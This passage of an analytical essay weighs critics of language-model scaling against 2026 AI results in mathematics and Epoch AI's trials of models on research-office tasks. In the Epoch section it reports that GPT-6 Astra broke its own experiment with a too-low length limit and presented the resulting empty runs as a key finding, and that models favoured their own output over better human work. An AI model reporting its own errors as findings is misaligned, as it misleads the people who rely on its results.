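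Sutton's lesson may not apply everywhere. In notes on Sutton's essay, Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers build in the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the lesson applies more to subjects that researchers understand poorly. This weakens the essay as evidence against a compact law of thought. Built-in rules may have failed in speech and vision because no short law exists, or because researchers built in the wrong one.

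*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) offers the chess program Stockfish as another exception, since it became the strongest by combining clever search with a small neural network. But search and learning are the two methods that Sutton recommends, and the network replaced a hand-written way of judging positions. Stockfish better supports the claim that a larger network isn't always the best use of computing power.

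### Whether a training recipe explains the result

Critics can reply that a short recipe for producing something doesn't explain how it works. Lillicrap and Kording admit that although they understand the training code completely, nobody they know can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. The same code would produce a chess player if run on chess games, so it can't by itself explain why English speakers reject "I love herself".

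Much of the explanation has to come from the training data, which is far from compact. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether scientists will have to include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, in their account of how vision works.

Physicists also can't predict anything from Newton's law until they have the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies. But for the planets these are a few dozen numbers, and a physicist can trace the result back to them. A language model needs trillions of tokens, and nobody can trace how they produced a particular ability. Natural selection is a closer parallel, because it is a short principle that explains how organs came to exist, but physiologists still had to find out separately how a kidney works.

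In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a more informative theory of the training process, which they call learning mechanics. They see complexity as the main obstacle, since researchers can already record every parameter at every step of training. They hope to describe averages, as the gas laws do. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this approach would work for the brain, because gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose traces of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime.

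Learning mechanics aims more modestly to predict things such as how the loss falls or how training settings should change with a network's size. It has had some success with training settings, and developers can now find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a much wider one. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with the laws of Kepler and Boyle, but acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in realistic cases. The field therefore has patterns like Kepler's but does not yet have a theory like Newton's to explain them. Simon and colleagues also say that such a theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, so it would not give linguists the explanation they want.

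### Short laws that require long calculations

Even where a compact law exists, it may not lead to a compact way of making predictions. For several bodies that attract one another, Newton's law gives the acceleration of each body i as

aᵢ = G Σ mⱼ(rⱼ − rᵢ) / |rⱼ − rᵢ|³

where the sum runs over all the other bodies j, r is a body's position and m is its mass. With two bodies, the solution is a simple curve such as an ellipse. With three there is no general formula, so a computer has to advance the bodies in small steps, and in many arrangements a tiny error at the start grows exponentially.

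The weather behaves in a similar way. Meteorologists know the equations for the movement of air, but they need supercomputers and vast numbers of measurements to make a forecast. Suppose that errors double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately would then extend a useful forecast by about 20 days, and extending it by another 20 would require a further factor of 1,000. Needing ever more data and computing power for each improvement therefore doesn't prove that a system is missing the underlying mechanism.

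Kodner and colleagues regard weather models as tools and reserve the word "theory" for an understanding of the mechanism. That distinction is reasonable for a scientist, but an engineer still needs the tool. Even if someone discovered a short law of language, a machine that could hold a conversation might still need an enormous amount of computing power and stored detail. The law would still be valuable, just as meteorologists' equations let them study a warmer climate or the atmosphere of another planet, where a model fitted only to past weather might fail.

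### Which claims survive without a short law

If intelligence had no compact law, the claim that scaling is the wrong path would lose its comparison with Newton, but it could survive as a claim about learning. Children master a language from far fewer words than a model reads, so a much more efficient way of learning evidently exists, even if what they learn has no short description. Finding it might make today's training methods obsolete, though much of the present work would carry over if the new method also used neural networks.

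The claim about explanation would still hold, since people can read and check even a very long grammar, but it would be weaker. Linguists could no longer defend a theory that covers less of the language by pointing to Copernicus, whose simpler system turned out to be on the right track. They would have to show that their longer theories explain enough of what people say.

The stalling and ceiling claims don't depend on premise 5. Developers could run out of money or data whether or not there is a law to find. A model could also fail at unfamiliar work because it is missing thousands of separate mechanisms rather than one.

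## Whether a missing mechanism limits what models can do

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever all expect language models to fall short of general human ability, but each thinks the models lack something different. If premise 4 is true, the shortfall will appear when a model has to work far beyond its training data. In 2026, language models settled famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, yet even the best could not do the everyday work of a small research organisation to the organisation's usual standard.

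### Four accounts of what is missing

LeCun thinks a system has to learn mainly by observing the physical world, and he often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second, so the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A large model's training text, at 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, is about the same size and would take a person thousands of lifetimes to read.

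In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports his point that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although any teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. He accepts that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, because they involve predictable sequences, but he said that most of what happens in the world is much harder to predict.

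His alternative is a world model that a system can use to plan because it has learned physical regularities and causes. He left Meta to build such models at his startup, AMI, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His designs predict a summary of the next moment instead of every pixel, so they don't have to predict how each leaf on a tree will move.

The calculation counts the bytes the eyes send, but most of them repeat what the eyes sent a moment earlier. Children who are blind from birth get none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason. In the November interview that Sina reported, LeCun criticized the industry's heavy reliance on enlarging text-based models, but developers now train the leading models on images as well. His point about cars is weak evidence against language models in particular, since most self-driving systems are not built on them.

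Marcus thinks neural networks approximate functions without learning them. In an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he describes an experiment he published in 1998. He trained a small network on the function f(x) = x, which returns the number it receives, using only even numbers written in binary. The network copied some even numbers it had not seen but consistently failed on odd ones.

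The network failed on odd numbers because it was trained only on even ones, which end in 0 in binary, so the last output digit was 0 in every example. The last input digit was also always 0, so the connections leading from it had no effect and training never adjusted them. Given 7, which is 111 in binary, such a network tends to return 110, which is 6. The examples fit the rule "copy the number" and the rule "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" equally well. This network's inductive bias favoured the second rule, whereas a person would choose the first.

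Marcus proposes combining neural networks with classical AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols. For example, a program that contains the rule f(x) = x works for every number. He compares the combination to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, one fast and automatic and the other slow and deliberate. He expects the combination to get only "part of the way there".

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton objected that language models learn to imitate what people say but get no feedback from the world on whether they were right. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he does not count next-token prediction as a real goal because the predictions don't change what happens next. He wants agents that act, observe the consequences and keep learning from them throughout their lives, with no separate training stage. Reinforcement learning after pretraining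 supplies part of this, but it normally ends before the developer releases the model.

Sutskever told Patel that models' most basic problem is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best competitors. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so. He proposes returning to research on why people generalise so well. He has ideas about this but declined to describe them, so nobody outside his company can assess them.

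### Where they disagree

When Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, LeCun publicly mocked him. LeCun now agrees that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, but he still expects deep learning to get there with a different design. Marcus wants to add explicit rules from outside deep learning. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" warns against building human knowledge into AI, and that warning may well apply to Marcus's rules.

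LeCun and Sutton also disagree about reward. Sutton treats it as central, while LeCun has advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning for planning with a world model, and to use rewards only when the planning fails.

LeCun's calculation suggests that children don't learn from less data than models do, because a child has seen as much as a model has read. Sutskever grants that evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have helped, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than models do. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, not just more data of the right kind.

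These four proposals can't all describe the main thing that language models lack, so the critics' agreement that something is missing gives little support to any one of them.

Many AI researchers share their doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

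The result shows that the critics are not a fringe. However, respondents could have given this answer whether they think one small idea is missing or reject neural networks altogether. They may also have had different ideas of what "current approaches" included, since models trained to reason had been available for only about six months. AI researchers also have a poor record as forecasters, having badly underestimated progress in mathematics.

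### Alexander's reply to the critics

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, but denies that AGI must therefore be far away. He thinks the important question is how big a change is needed. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, as the brain does, and probably deep learning, so the critics may only be asking for something as new as the transformer was in 2017.

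To estimate how long that might take, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

P = T/(T + t).

The transformer is nine years old, so T is 9. This gives a 25 per cent chance that the next idea of that size will arrive within three years, and a 50 per cent chance that it will arrive within nine. For an idea as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25 per cent chance of arrival within about five years. He thinks these waits are, if anything, too long, because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI will soon help them.

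The same formula gives a 25 per cent chance that the next advance comparable to the transformer will take more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next one comparable to deep learning will take more than 48, so it also allows for a long delay. The formula is very crude. In 1500, Ptolemy's system was about 1,350 years old, and the formula would have given only a 3 per cent chance that a replacement would appear by 1543, when Copernicus published his book. The estimates also depend on which past advances Alexander chose to count.

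Alexander's other argument, which doesn't depend on the rule, is that companies have little reason to risk a new method while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing proposals, and then they could use the computing power they already have on whichever one succeeded. Something like this happened in late 2024, when larger pretraining runs disappointed and developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But Marcus thinks investment in language models has left "no oxygen" for other approaches. If he is right, the companies may find fewer usable proposals than Alexander expects.

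Alexander's reply shows that the ceiling claim, even if true, wouldn't imply that human-level AI is decades away. It doesn't address whether the claim is true.

### Mathematics beyond the training data

Mathematics is a severe test of premise 4 because a proof has to cover cases that no data contain. For example, the Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which control how evenly the prime numbers are spread, lie on a single line. If it is true, the number of primes up to n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than √n. Computers have checked more than 12 trillion of these zeros and found every one on the line, but checking can't prove the hypothesis because there are infinitely many zeros.

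On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude models. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that it also proves a more general version and runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library confirmed the proof the next day. Aaronson also describes an earlier AI result, which had shown that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie at most 3/8 away from the critical line.

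In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May. Because the conjecture is about growth, the disproof needed an infinite family of arrangements and an argument that covered all of them, rather than a single arrangement. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites this problem as an example of "significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics".

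By contrast, an explicit counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions by July. The conjecture says that if a transformation of space given by polynomials multiplies volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

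These successes were part of a wider trend. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people had achieved over the previous decade. So although two of the best-known results are counterexamples, the data don't support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding them, perhaps by trying huge numbers of candidates.

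The share was similar among the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 21 per cent of them were counterexamples and that 63 per cent fully solved the problem. It also reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems to the model, so the model made progress on about one in eleven.

A critic could still say that the models only recombine known techniques. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), in which mathematicians responded to the release, contains some evidence of recombination. Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative" and repeated a common saying that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which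 they apply again and again. If recombining known techniques doesn't count as going beyond the data, then most human mathematics doesn't go beyond it either.

If the models that produced the proofs have learned the mechanism, meaning the rules of valid argument and a sense of which steps are likely to lead to a proof, then premise 2 is therefore wrong about mathematics. If they lack it, premise 4 is wrong, because they went far beyond their data anyway.

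### Checkers, search and human guidance

A third explanation from the critics is that something outside the model supplied the mechanism. A proof checker contains the exact rules of logic, so a model can guess and leave the checker to reject its mistakes. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts. With 5,000 attempts and a reliable checker, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding a correct proof. Without a checker, it has thousands of attempted proofs, nearly all of them wrong, and no way to tell whether any is right.

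Checking matters even more in a long proof. If each of the 17.4 million lines had an independent 99.99 per cent chance of being right and nobody corrected any errors, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 10⁷⁵⁶. LeCun's argument that errors must ruin any long enough output is correct on those assumptions, but they no longer hold when a checker allows errors to be found and corrected.

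Marcus makes several of these points in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), published two days after the proof. He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the models for months. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics that many people spent years writing. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which did not carry over to much else.

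He is right about the human guidance and the checker, but he overstates the length of the proof by repeating Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages. Alpöge later admitted that the figure was a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the true length at about 60,000. The comparison with Deep Blue is also misleading, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and analyse documents.

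The October results depended much less on outside help. Almost all came from one AI agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others, so checking still improved the work, but the model had evidently found many proofs without that checking.

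The same shift happened at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with systems that worked in formal languages, including Lean, so a program could check their reasoning. In 2025, its gold-medal system wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and people marked them.

### Whether the proofs vindicate scaling or the critics

Symbolic theorem provers date from the 1950s and Lean from 2013, but neither produced anything like the results of 2026 without language models, so rule-based checking alone was not enough. A larger pretraining run alone wasn't enough either. Size raised scores a great deal on AIME, a mathematics contest, but reinforcement learning with longer reasoning raised them more. OpenAI reported 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 36.7 per cent for the much larger GPT-4.5, neither of which was trained to reason at length. A smaller reasoning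 model, o3-mini, scored 87.3 per cent.

The evidence therefore supports parts of both positions. The prediction that bigger pretraining runs would be enough was wrong, or at least was never fully tested. But language models have not had to be replaced in mathematics so far, because the additions worked by building on a language model and improved with more compute.

Marcus deserves some credit for a narrower forecast he made in February 2025, that longer reasoning would help mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can produce large amounts of verified data. Sutton also deserves some credit. He and David Silver argued in 2025 that AI would have to learn from its own experience, and they cited DeepMind's Lean-based system as an early example because it had generated about a hundred million proofs by interacting with the checker. But that system started from proofs written by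 people, and it didn't keep learning in the world, which Sutton wants AI to do.

The results are less relevant to the other two. They didn't require the kind of world model LeCun wants, but he had already accepted that language models suit mathematics. Sutskever's main concern is that models learn less efficiently than people, and the results don't show otherwise.

Whether success will spread beyond mathematics depends largely on what can be tested. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. He and Marcus nearly agree on this limit but disagree about how much can be tested. Chip design and drug screening are probably partly testable, since tests exist but can be slow or expensive. The quality of a lesson plan mostly can't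 be tested definitively.

The proof also gives some support to the explanation claim. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs haven't done so. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas. However, unlike a good fit with epicycles, a checked proof establishes that the statement is true, and anyone can inspect any step.

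### Ordinary work at a research group

Epoch AI's tests of real work show that a large gap remains outside mathematics. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision.

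The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement. While running a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. No checker was in place to reject the conclusion, and noticing the mistake required judging whether the result made sense.

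Epoch AI had already removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

The November round included newer models, but again none met the standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

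If some models resemble Sutskever's first student, we would expect to see models tie on benchmarks but differ at real work, as they did here by 17 points. But the tasks were few and came from one unusual employer. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score also rose by 17 points in about a month, so scores don't appear to have reached a limit.

AI is similarly uneven in research mathematics. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight estimates that AI makes research mathematicians about 50 per cent more productive, although it can often do in minutes what used to take them hours. Their work also includes thinking of theorems worth proving and explaining them clearly, and AI is still bad at some parts of that work.

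### Learning from less data and learning on the job

Language models still train on far more words than a person ever hears. Part of this gap seems avoidable. The BabyLM Challenge limits training text to 100 million words, about what a child might hear in ten years. In 2023, its winning designs scored higher on tests of mainly grammar and sentence understanding than some models trained on trillions of words. But they went over the text hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences once. The contest also didn't test whether a model could learn law or programming from so little text. The results suggest that models need enormous datasets mostly for knowledge and skills other than grammar.

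People also learn a job by doing it. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so whatever it learns on the job has to fit into its current input or into notes it can read later.

Models can learn a surprising amount this way. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the contest Chollet co-founded, consists of small games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to discover by playing. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. This is strong evidence that a language model can cope with rules it has never seen, at least when the rules are simple and the game gives feedback.

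The office tasks are less encouraging. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, and the model still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the models' weaknesses. A new employee corrected for the same mistake would remember the correction a year later. A model could keep a note, but it would have to recognise when the note applied.

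Updating a model's parameters while it works would come closer to human learning, but new training can damage what a network has already learned. The orbit network, for instance, lost most of its information about force after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. Developers can avoid the problem by training for each common job in advance. Such training is much harder for jobs that depend on the habits of a single office, where few examples exist and nobody has written down what counts as good work.

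### Which ceilings remain

The mathematical results refute three versions of the ceiling claim: that systems built around language models can't solve problems people haven't already solved, that small errors must ruin every long piece of reasoning, and that such systems will stay below the best human experts in every intellectual field.

A ceiling on pretraining alone remains possible. Developers now combine it with so much else that the leading models don't test it.

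The best-supported remaining version of the claim that a missing mechanism limits models concerns work that nobody can check quickly. Epoch AI's tests and METR's results both show models doing worse where success depends on judgement. Scores on such work have also been rising, so it isn't clear whether this weakness is permanent or temporary.

The claim that language models can't learn a new job the way people do also stands for now, and Sutton and Sutskever emphasize it most. LeCun's version, which is about the physical world, stands too, because proofs and software provide almost no evidence about whether it is true.

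How far these gaps keep models below general human ability depends on how that ability is defined. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he admits, most actual jobs.

The wrong-path claim is harder to test because it compares language models with systems that don't yet exist. None of the four critics' proposals has produced a system that matches language models across the range of tasks they do. If one eventually does, language models may have helped researchers discover it, since they already write much of the code used in AI research. In that case, the new system's success would be a weak argument that researchers should have avoided language models.
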